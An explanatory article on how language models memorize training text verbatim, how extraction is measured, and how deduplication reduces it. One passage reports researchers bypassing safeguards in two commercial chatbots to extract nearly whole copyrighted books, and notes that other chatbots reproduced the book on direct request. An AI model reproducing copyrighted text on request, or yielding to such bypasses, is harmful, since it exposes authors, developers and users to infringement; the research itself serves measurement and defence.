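# Training language models to know a text without reproducing it verbatim

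## How a language model comes to hold a text word for word

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, including web pages, news articles, computer code and books. The trained model can retain the content of any of these texts, which lets it answer questions about a novel or summarize its plot. It can also retain the exact wording, which lets it continue the novel word for word from the opening line. Researchers call this verbatim reproduction, or regurgitation. They call a text memorized when the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode it strongly enough for the model to produce it again.

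Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, for a hundred passes each. They trained one copy the ordinary way and the other with the goldfish loss, a variant that leaves some of the text out of what the model learns to predict. They then gave both models the book's first sentence, up to the word "thank". The ordinary model continued with J. K. Rowling's text. The goldfish model had kept the chapter's subject, at least in outline, but not its wording. It produced "you", ended the sentence, and went on with new sentences about whether the family were witches or wizards.

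Released models differ just as sharply. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) got a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by prompting it with the first few words. They also measured how much of the book each model would reproduce in short stretches, at least one time in a hundred, when given the text just before. The share was 91% for Llama and 0.4% for Pythia 12B, a smaller research model that also had the book in its training data.

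### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the Harry Potter experiment, "Drive" was one token, "Privet" two and "Dursley" three. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training runs on the same predictions. The model processes a passage and, at each position, gives some probability to the token that in fact comes next. The training software then adjusts the weights so that this probability will be a little higher next time. The quantity it tries to make small is the loss:

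Loss(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ), summed over i = 1 to N

θ stands for the weights, N for the number of tokens in the passage and xᵢ for the token at position i. Each token adds to the sum the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 1% adds 4.6, one given 50% adds 0.69, and one given 99.9% adds 0.001.

Pretraining, on raw text, is the first and longest run of this kind. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Developers then usually fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Researchers mostly study memorization in base models, because a model that continues text is easier to test for recitation than one that replies to it.

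The loss formula does not distinguish learning from memorizing. A model can lower its loss by learning grammar, facts and style, which help it predict many passages but only narrow down the wording of any particular sentence. After "They were the last people you'd expect to be involved in", English allows dozens of continuations, and a model that has learned only English has to spread its probability over them. The loss on the next token approaches zero only if the model gives Rowling's choice a probability close to one, and the surest way to do that is to have stored the passage. Models have limited capacity and, as Cooper and colleagues note, cannot memorize all of their enormous training sets, so only some texts are stored in the weights word for word.

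### The arithmetic of recitation

If a model gives every correct token in a passage the same probability p, and each token is sampled from the model's probabilities, the model reproduces a run of n tokens word for word with probability p^n. Hans and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.999, it reproduces a 256-token passage 77.4% of the time. At p = 0.99, the figure is 7.6%.

| Probability per token | 3 tokens (a name, a date) | 16 tokens | 256 tokens |
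|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 77.4% |
| 0.99 | 97.0% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| 0.95 | 85.7% | 44.0% | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 18.5% | about 2 in a trillion |

A fact takes far fewer words to state than a long quotation, so it is less affected when a model becomes less certain of each word. A drop in certainty that makes it practically impossible to recite a page still lets the model get a name or a date right most of the time. This is the main reason to think that a developer could prevent the quotation and keep the knowledge.

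This calculation is simplified, however, and makes prevention look easier than it is. Instead of drawing at random, software can always take the most likely token, so the correct token only has to rank first, whether its probability is 60% or 99.9%. Cooper and colleagues report that passages with roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance under random drawing often come out nearly verbatim this way on the first try. A recitation can also continue after a wrong token. Stanford AI Lab lists altered versions of the Dursley sentence, one about a Mr and Mrs Weasley and another with the wrong house number, that still trigger Rowling's "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The output can therefore be a near-verbatim copy even when the model makes a mistake.

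### Content without wording, and wording without content

In ordinary models, verbatim recall and knowledge of a text tend to grow together. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) gave models 200-word excerpts from popular copyrighted novels to continue, and separately asked them short questions about the books. Llama 3 8B copied the next 50 words almost exactly in 0.2% of cases and scored 18.6 out of 100 on the questions. The 70B version copied in 10.5% of cases and scored 40.0. A developer can thus avoid most verbatim copying by using a small model, but that model will also know much less about the books.

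A model can also memorize a text's wording without being able to use its content. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies for 100,000 invented people, each giving six facts such as birth date, university and employer. They trained a small model on one biography per person until it could reproduce them token by token. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. When they instead trained the model on five biographies per person, each worded and ordered differently, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

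Their probes of the model's internal states suggest why. When the model was trained on a single version of each biography, the probes could almost never recover the employer's name from the model's state at the person's name. They could recover it only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had learned the employer as a continuation of the preceding sentences, which a question about the person doesn't include. When the wording varied, the model linked the facts to the person's name.

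A larger experiment supports this. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) studied memorization in models of up to 8 billion parameters by inserting chosen texts into the training data a known number of times. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered personal details from a name alone more accurately after training on paraphrased biographies than on exact copies, which suggests that verbatim repetition is not the best way to teach a text's content.

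Hans and colleagues come closest to what developers want, a model that knows a text without reproducing it verbatim. They scored how close models' continuations were in meaning to the training text. The ordinary model scored 97%, the goldfish model 75%, and a model that had never seen the text 5%. The ordinary model reproduced 85% of the passages exactly, while the goldfish model reproduced none.

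Still, the two overlap inside the model. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) replaced parts of a model's internal state while it recited a passage, and found that only some of the words depended on the prompt. In the Dursley sentence, "thank" depends on the family's name, but "much" depends only on the "thank" and "very" just before it. The model seems to store part of the passage and fill in the rest from its general knowledge of English. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorized wording will be very hard to remove from a trained model without damaging its other abilities.

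### What makes a model memorize

The standard account dates from 2022. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, took passages from the training data of the GPT-Neo models, gave each model the opening of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They identified three drivers:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points.
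- **Repetition.** The share rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data.
- **Length of the prompt.** The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of the original and 65% after 450.

Better guessing does not explain these results. GPT-2, a comparable model trained on other data, completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Carlini and colleagues deliberately sampled many heavily repeated passages, so these percentages do not describe training data as a whole. Unlike greater model size or more repetition, a longer prompt adds nothing to the weights and only brings out more of what they already hold.

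In later experiments, Wei and colleagues found that the effect of repetition depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the whole training set. A model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the same inserted texts less strongly than one trained on 100 billion. The form of training also matters. Some developers train models to fill gaps in the middle of a text, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) found that verbatim recall in such models grew roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions.

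A language model seems to memorize little of a text from a single exposure. When Huang and colleagues showed a 6.9-billion-parameter model a new passage once, it could reproduce about 12 tokens of it at best. They also examined passages that the model could recite even though the training data apparently contained very few copies. These were passages such as templates, number series and slight variants of common texts, which a model can complete without having stored that particular passage.

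General trends are a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models do not memorize most books. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, yet it memorized practically all of *1984*. Larger models do not always memorize more of a given book, either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reliably reproduced less of the novel *Sandman Slim* than Pythia 12B did. Cooper and colleagues expected memorization to differ for popular books because other sources repeat their text. Wei and colleagues partly tested this by inserting passages from popular and obscure books equally often, after removing other copies, and found almost no difference in memorization. That suggests that stray copies and quotations matter more than fame itself, though their models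 were far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B.

### When in training it happens

Memorization starts early in training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used published snapshots of the Pythia models from throughout training to follow passages that the finished models can recite. Within the first 1% of training, the loss on these passages already differed from the loss on comparable ones. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, a 1-billion-parameter model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would later recite. Unbroken recitation came later, as expected, since it requires predicting every token in a row correctly.

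The same work, published in September 2026, suggests why repetition matters. For passages with many copies, weight updates from the rest of the training data kept weakening the memory, and each new copy restored it. Some passages with five copies or fewer stayed memorized without this restoration, apparently because other updates barely changed the weights that stored them. It is unclear how well this fits the finding that rare passages are mostly reconstructions. Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive text, but they studied only 32 passages of each type, in models with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

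A model's memory of a text fades when the text stops appearing in training, as expected if memories need repair. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorized more strongly than the same texts spread over the whole run. The effect also appears in ordinary training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models give higher probability to examples from later in training. The pattern is regular enough to identify most fine-tuned descendants of a model from the order of its training data.

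The findings on timing are harder to reconcile. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training. Huang and colleagues inserted the same passages at different stages and found that a snapshot of the model from past the halfway point retained longer stretches than earlier snapshots did. Biderman and colleagues call for a theory combining a model's spare capacity, its command of language and the competition from other data. For now, nobody can reliably predict before training a large model which passages it will memorize.

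### Why developers want the content and not the wording

Professionally written and edited text is good training material, but much of it is under copyright, and several developers have trained on pirated books to get it. Models do not seem to need to recite a text to benefit from training on it. When Hans and colleagues added Wikipedia articles to a model's training data, its score on a test of yes-or-no questions rose as much under the goldfish loss as under the ordinary loss. Copyright law gives developers another reason to want models that learn from a text without reciting it, since the law generally protects an author's expression but leaves facts free for anyone to use.

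Recitation exposes a developer to lawsuits, and customers who publish the output may infringe copyright without knowing it. It is also a privacy problem when the memorized text contains someone's address or medical details. Fine-tuning a model into an assistant does not remove the risk. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering four whole books, nearly verbatim, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial product.

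To limit verbatim copying, developers can remove repeated copies or reword texts before training. During training, they can change the loss so that the model never learns to predict certain tokens, or label protected text and use the labels later to switch copying off. After training, they can alter the model to weaken what it has memorized, or leave it unchanged and check its output for quotations.

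## Measuring how much text a model can reproduce

Published estimates of how much training text a model can reproduce range from a fraction of a percent to nearly all of a book. They vary partly because the models and texts differ, and partly because researchers test them in different ways. To judge whether a method prevents recitation, readers need to know which test its developers used and what it can miss.

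Nobody can read a memorized text directly from a model's weights, so researchers try to get the model to output it, which they call extraction. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes extraction from memorization. It defines a text as memorized if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Memorization in this sense happens during training, whether or not anyone later prompts for the text. A successful extraction is therefore strong evidence of memorization, but a failed one may only mean that the researcher used the wrong prompt.

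### The standard test

The usual test for a base model has four steps:

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50, the prefix, as a prompt.
3. Let it write 50 more by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most likely next token.
4. Compare the output with the true continuation, the suffix. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 tokens match.

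Researchers repeat this test on many passages and report the share that match. Cooper and colleagues note that developers use it in the reports they publish with new models.

The length of 50 tokens, about 37 English words, is meant to rule out coincidence. Any fluent model will sometimes produce the same five words as a novel. Accidental matches quickly become rare as the text gets longer, because each further word multiplies the ways the sentence could have continued (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how quickly in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), cited in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026). The open model OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token suffixes from text outside its training data about 24%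 as often as suffixes from text inside it. At 50 tokens, it completed 0.02% of the outside suffixes and 0.74% of the inside ones.

### The chance of an exact copy

The standard test gives a yes or a no for each passage, based on a single output. But chatbots and other products usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a copy on one occasion and something else on the next. Probabilistic extraction, a measure that Jamie Hayes and colleagues introduced, gives the chance of a copy instead. It is the product of the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens:

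p = P(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

To compute this, the software runs the model once over all 100 tokens and reads off the probability it gave each correct token, without generating any text.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the suffix only 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5% of the time, and reaching 0.1% takes an average of about 87% per token. Ordinary prose is far less predictable than that unless the model has memorized it.

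The standard yes-or-no test can miss a passage that a model is fairly likely to reproduce, such as one from *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that Llama 1 13B reproduces the suffix exactly with a probability of 14.3%. Someone who tried ten times would have a 79% chance of getting at least one exact copy. The test misses the passage because the greedy continuation, which has a probability of 14.8%, differs slightly from Fitzgerald's wording. A third version, also nearly identical to the original, has a probability of 6.7%. Together the three make up almost 36% of outputs, and most readers would recognize any of them as the original.

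Researchers count an output as a near-verbatim copy if inserting, deleting or replacing at most a set number of tokens would turn it into the original. Adding up the probabilities of all such copies is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are over a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Reliably estimating a one-in-a-thousand risk by generating outputs and counting the copies takes about 100,000 outputs per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead use a form of beam search, which extends several of the most probable continuations side by side, and add up the probabilities of the near-verbatim copies among them. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the true risk and takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

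For OLMo 2 32B, including near-verbatim copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some cases the chance of an exact copy was zero while the chance of a near-verbatim one was over 85%. A model made to get an occasional token wrong could therefore pass an exact-match test while still reproducing nearly all of the text.

### Scores for longer outputs

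Exact matching becomes useless for outputs of hundreds or thousands of tokens, where a single changed comma would count as a failure. A common alternative is Rouge-L. To compute it, the software finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the original. (Some versions also take the length of the output into account.)

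Suppose the original is "the old cat slept on the warm stone step" and the model writes "the cat slept all day on the step". Treating each word as a token, the shared sequence is "the cat slept on the step", six of the original's nine words, for a Rouge-L score of 0.67. But the longest unbroken phrase they share is two words long. Rouge-L can therefore make a loose resemblance look like copying. Unrelated texts also score above zero, because English prose shares words such as "the" and "of". *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) puts the score for unrelated passages at about 0.18. It also reports the longest unbroken run, which distinguishes a 250-word quotation from 250 matching words scattered through a text.

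*Extracting books from production language models*, by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, introduced near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, to measure how much of a whole book a model reproduces. The software finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeats the search in the text before and after it. It joins neighbouring runs separated by at most two words and discards any resulting block shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100. The nv-recall is the number of matched words in the remaining blocks divided by the number of words in the book.

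This measure is deliberately strict. It leaves out the words in the gaps, and it can miss passages the model reproduced out of order. In one example from *Frankenstein*, several fragments with small errors between them joined into a single block of 141 words. In another, from *The Da Vinci Code*, every match was too short to count.

### How much of a book comes out

Copyright disputes concern particular books, so Cooper and colleagues moved the 100-token test through each book in steps of ten characters. For *The Great Gatsby*, this produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

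The threshold makes a large difference. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book, the earlier figure of 91%, at a one-in-a-hundred chance, falls to 75% at one in ten and 43% at one in two. Prompt length also makes a large difference. The same model's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and almost 80% with 800-token ones. But for most of the books that the team tested with prompts of different lengths, coverage levelled off well before it reached the whole text.

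Developers' choices seem to affect how much a model memorizes as much as its size does. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Within the Llama family, newer models generally memorized more of particular books than older models of similar size. Even in the largest Llama models, most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, but many had more than 10%.

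High coverage does not mean that someone without the book could get it from the model, because the test uses half of every passage as the prompt. The nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book came from a separate experiment, in which the model was given the opening words and then continued from its own output. The result scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

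Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders usually cannot see the probabilities, and developers train the models to refuse some requests and may filter the output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them by supplying a book's opening and then repeatedly asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with direct requests. For the first Harry Potter book, nv-recall was 76.8% for Gemini, or about 59,000 of the novel's roughly 77,000 words, and 70.3% for Grok. The researchers had to bypass safeguards in the other two models, and then recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

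These are the best results, each from a single run, and settings differed between models, so they cannot be used to rank the four models. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, and the figures do not apply to their successors, which have different training data and safeguards.

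### Copying in ordinary use

Few people give a chatbot the opening of a novel and ask for the rest. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) examines how much text models reproduce in ordinary use. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as writing a travel blog post or explaining a concept. They then searched for matches in ten terabytes of web text, which they used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Between 7 and 15% of the models' output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. Rates were similar in more than 70,000 real conversations with older chatbots.

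But fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and the matches included stock phrases as well as rare wording. Longer matches were much less common, with about 2.5% of the outputs containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

Some of this overlap comes from how people ordinarily write about familiar subjects, so Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human writing. For stories and explanations, human writing overlapped with the web less than the models' writing did, and the typical human text had no 50-character match. Movie reviews were an exception on average, because some reviewers had plagiarized. The models' news articles also overlapped with existing text almost twice as much when the events were in their training data as when the events were too recent to be included.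 Memorization therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the overlap. Asking the models to be more original reduced the average overlap but did not prevent occasional very long copies.

Barmina and colleagues compared ordinary and worst-case prompts on the same models. They used three base models with public training data, including the fairly recent OLMo 3 32B, and searched that data for matches to every output. The ranges below cover four combinations of model and training data.

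| What the model received | Outputs containing a copied run of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The gap between the first and third rows comes mainly from the prompts. A model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, and 50 tokens from a particular document may leave only one likely continuation, while an everyday sentence leaves many. Worst-case studies of books widen the gap further by choosing the most heavily memorized titles and reporting the most successful run.

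The last row shows that a prompt from the training data is not necessarily the worst case. With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced a long copy in 41.4% of its outputs, at least three times its rate with real openings. Most of these copies were coding exercises or other code, while the other models mostly copied licenses, templates and old newspaper notices. This sort of text recurs so often in training data that a model may default to it when nothing in the context suggests other text. Publishers would rarely sue over it, but some of the copied passages occurred only once in the training data. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, and further training into assistants could raise or lower these rates.

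Even a low everyday rate can produce many copies. If one response in 10,000 contains a 1,000-character copy, a service that generates a million responses a day will produce about a hundred such copies. A developer needs the everyday rate to estimate how often users will receive copied text, and the worst-case rate to know what someone could extract by trying.

### Matches that do not prove memorization

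A match can also come from the prompt. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence can do so without having memorized it. Cooper sees a subtler form of this problem in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on recall after fine-tuning. Its prompts were detailed plot summaries of the book excerpts being tested, so they supplied names, events and some of the wording. The paper reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but its measure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. In 24 of 243 cases, the measure was between 20 and 51% even though no single output contained more than 20 consecutive words from its excerpt.

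Cooper accepts that other results in the paper, with unbroken runs of hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, but objects to the headline percentages. Nobody can say how far chance and the summaries inflated those percentages, because the paper did not apply the same measure to books published after the models' training.

Cooper and colleagues ran that kind of check, a negative control, on their own method by testing Llama models on four books from 2025, which could not have been in the models' training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix came close to the one-in-a-thousand threshold. In one of the novels, the likeliest of some 62,000 suffixes had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could complete only a few passages, including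 verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which were probably in its training data from other sources.

This last result points to the harder problem that a model can complete a passage from a document its developers never used. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the passages each could complete. They then removed every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models could still complete about 40% of the passages.

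The researchers found near-duplicates in the remaining data for every surviving passage they looked up. One survivor was a version of the Declaration of Independence passage beginning "We hold these truths to be self-evident" that says "all men (and women)". Ordinary copies of the Declaration had stayed in the data. When Liu and colleagues also removed all text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, about 1% of the passages survived, mostly predictable patterns such as lists of months or Roman numerals. They used 25-token suffixes, half the standard length, which makes such patterns easier to complete. They found no case of a model independently composing the same original prose.

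### Comparison with a model that never saw the text

The cleanest way to find out what training on a text contributed is to train a second model without it, known as a counterfactual model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the formal definition, which comes from Zhang and colleagues (2023). For a text x:

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

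The score can be any measure of how well a model predicts or reproduces x, and the averages run over many models trained on different random subsets of the data. Suppose models trained with a passage complete it 90% of the time and models trained without it 5% of the time. The effect of training on the passage is the difference, 85 percentage points. If the second figure were 88%, the effect would be only two points, even though models trained with the passage would still complete it 90% of the time.

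A famous quotation could easily produce the second pattern, because many other documents contain copies of it. Counterfactual memorization measures what one document contributed, which is useful to an owner who wants to know whether leaving it out would have made a difference. It does not measure whether the model will reproduce the words. The difference can be small when both rates are high, and a developer who wants to prevent recitation would still have a problem.

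Training many large models twice is usually too expensive, so researchers use substitutes. They can test newly published books, as in the negative controls above, or use a model whose developers left the text out. They can also choose at random which texts to insert into the training data, as in the *Hubble* experiments, and compare them with the texts left out. With each substitute, researchers must watch for stray copies of the text in the training data, and outsiders generally cannot check what a commercial model was trained on.

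### Where the prompt starts

Xu and colleagues found that results can also depend on which part of a document the prompt comes from. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web pages mixed with public-domain books, in segments of 8,192 tokens, and repeated some segments up to 128 times. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of a segment, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 without a mistake for 248 of the 500 segments repeated 128 times.

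Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started even slightly further into the segment. Xu and colleagues call this the offset effect and suggest that the models rely on a segment's earliest tokens to retrieve the rest. A model trained without access to the special marker at the start of each document behaved the same way, so the marker was not the cause.

The effect complicates the usual finding that longer prompts bring out more memorized text. Xu and colleagues found that short prompts worked best in the two smaller models when taken from the very start of a segment, while the largest model did well with prompts of any length. Longer prompts worked better when taken from further into the segment, but recall never fully matched that for prompts from the start. This fits the results for *Beloved*, where most test passages began in the middle of the book.

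A developer who tests only passages from the middle of documents could therefore report little memorization in a model that recites from the beginning. Assuming that the middle is safe would also be a mistake. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced passages throughout *1984*, so at least some large models do not need the opening of a text they have memorized heavily. Xu and colleagues studied much smaller models, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

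Their experiments also show that a low similarity score can result from poor output. When the models trained on the mixed data failed to retrieve a passage, they often produced repetitive, incoherent text, which a measure of copying alone would count as an improvement.

### Testing what the model still knows

The simplest test of retained knowledge is to ask questions about the text. Questions about who a character meets, or where, have short answers that can be worded in any way, so a model can answer correctly without reciting the text. CopyBench, the source of the earlier figures on novels, uses such questions. It also checks whether models asked for original stories reuse a novel's events and characters, which can be copying even when no sentence matches.

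MUSE, a 2024 unlearning benchmark by Weijia Shi and colleagues, applies both kinds of test to news articles and the Harry Potter books. One score compares the model's continuation of a passage with the original, and another compares its answers to questions with the correct answers. MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten a text altogether, so lower scores are better on both. A developer who wants the model to keep the content would instead want a high score on the second.

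Questions can also produce false positives. A model could answer many questions about Harry Potter from reviews, fan sites and plot summaries without having trained on the novels. As with extraction, the solution is to compare the model with one that was not trained on the text, or to use obscure or invented texts. Questions can produce false negatives too. The models that could recite invented biographies but not answer questions about them had stored the facts in a form they could not use to answer questions. General tests of reasoning or school subjects can reveal that a method damaged the model, but they cannot replace questions about the text, because a model could do well on them without knowing anything about the book.

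A method for teaching a model a text without verbatim reproduction has to meet two standards at once. Extraction, including of near-verbatim copies, should be about as rare as from a model that never trained on the text. The model should also answer questions about the content roughly as well as one trained on the text in the ordinary way.

The goldfish experiment on similarity of meaning gives a rough example. Ordinary training raised the untrained model's score by 92 points. Goldfish training raised it by 70, about three-quarters as much, and the resulting model reproduced no passage exactly. Both results are good, but they come from easier versions of the two tests. A continuation that is close in meaning doesn't show that the model could answer a question, and a model with an exact-match rate of zero may still produce near-verbatim copies.

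## Removing repeated text and rewording it before training

Repetition is the easiest of the three drivers of memorization for a developer to reduce. A smaller model would know less, and users choose their own prompts, but training doesn't require many copies of the same passage. One 61-word passage about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents widely used for training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found it with software they had written to find and remove repeated text, a process called deduplication. C4's creators had already deleted duplicate paragraphs, but their method was too simple to catch everything.

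### Searching for exact copies

Comparing every document in C4 with every other would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. Lee and colleagues instead join the whole dataset into one long string and build a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end of the string, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the string "banana", the sorted list looks like this:

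| Starting position | Suffix | Opening shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

Sorting puts suffixes with the same opening next to each other, so the software only has to compare neighbours. In one pass down the list, it finds that "ana" begins at positions 4 and 2, and "na" at positions 5 and 3. In a training dataset, the software looks for neighbours that share at least 50 tokens, then deletes only the repeated stretch from one of the two documents. The work grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the method is practical for hundreds of gigabytes of text. Lee and colleagues found that 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, belonged to such repeats.

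### Searching for near-duplicates

This search can miss copies in which a few words have changed. Two newspapers may run the same agency story, one with "MINEOLA, N.Y." at the top and the other with "(AP)". Travel sites generate thousands of pages that differ only in the destination and the dates. Lee and colleagues looked for such near-duplicates with MinHash, a 1997 method that estimates how many short phrases two documents share.

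The Jaccard index of two texts is the number of phrases they share divided by the number of different phrases across both. For example, "the old cat slept on the warm stone step" and a copy with "cold" in place of "warm" each contain seven three-word phrases. They share four of the ten different phrases, so their index is 4/10 = 0.4. Changing one word has much less effect in a longer text, leaving the index at about 0.99 for a 500-word article.

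Computing the index for every pair of documents would again take too long. MinHash uses a hash function, which turns each phrase into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same phrase. For each document, the software keeps only the smallest number. The two cat sentences get the same smallest number only if the phrase with the lowest number, out of all ten, is one of the four they share. The chance of that is 4 in 10, which is their Jaccard index. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of smallest numbers, called a fingerprint, and the share of matching numbers in two fingerprints estimates the index.

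Lee and colleagues used five-token phrases and fingerprints of 9,000 numbers, in 450 groups of 20. The software flags two documents as a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with a Jaccard index of s, the probability of this is:

P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This formula gives a sharp cut-off. The software flags 99.5% of pairs with an index of 0.8, about 30% at 0.7 and less than 2% at 0.6. It then compares each flagged pair token by token and treats the two documents as duplicates if changing fewer than a fifth of the tokens would turn one into the other. In C4, it found one cluster of 250,933 near-identical documents.

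### What deduplication achieved

Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 and two more on deduplicated versions. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted how many tokens belonged to a copied run of at least 50 tokens.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
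| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying roughly tenfold, and the models predicted new text at least as well as before. Lee and colleagues did not check whether it harmed the models' knowledge, although they note that some tasks, such as answering questions without a reference text, depend on memorization. They also point out that attributions often recur across documents. Deleting repeats could therefore remove an attribution but leave the content it belongs to.

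Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, help explain why the effect was so large. They compared how often each 100-character string occurred in the training data of several small models with how often the models produced it. The models produced strings with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as strings with one. At that rate, deleting nine of the ten copies would reduce how often a model produces the string by about 99.9%, compared with 90% if output were proportional to the number of copies.

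Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million texts from each of two models by Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data, while the one trained on C4 with exact repeats removed reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

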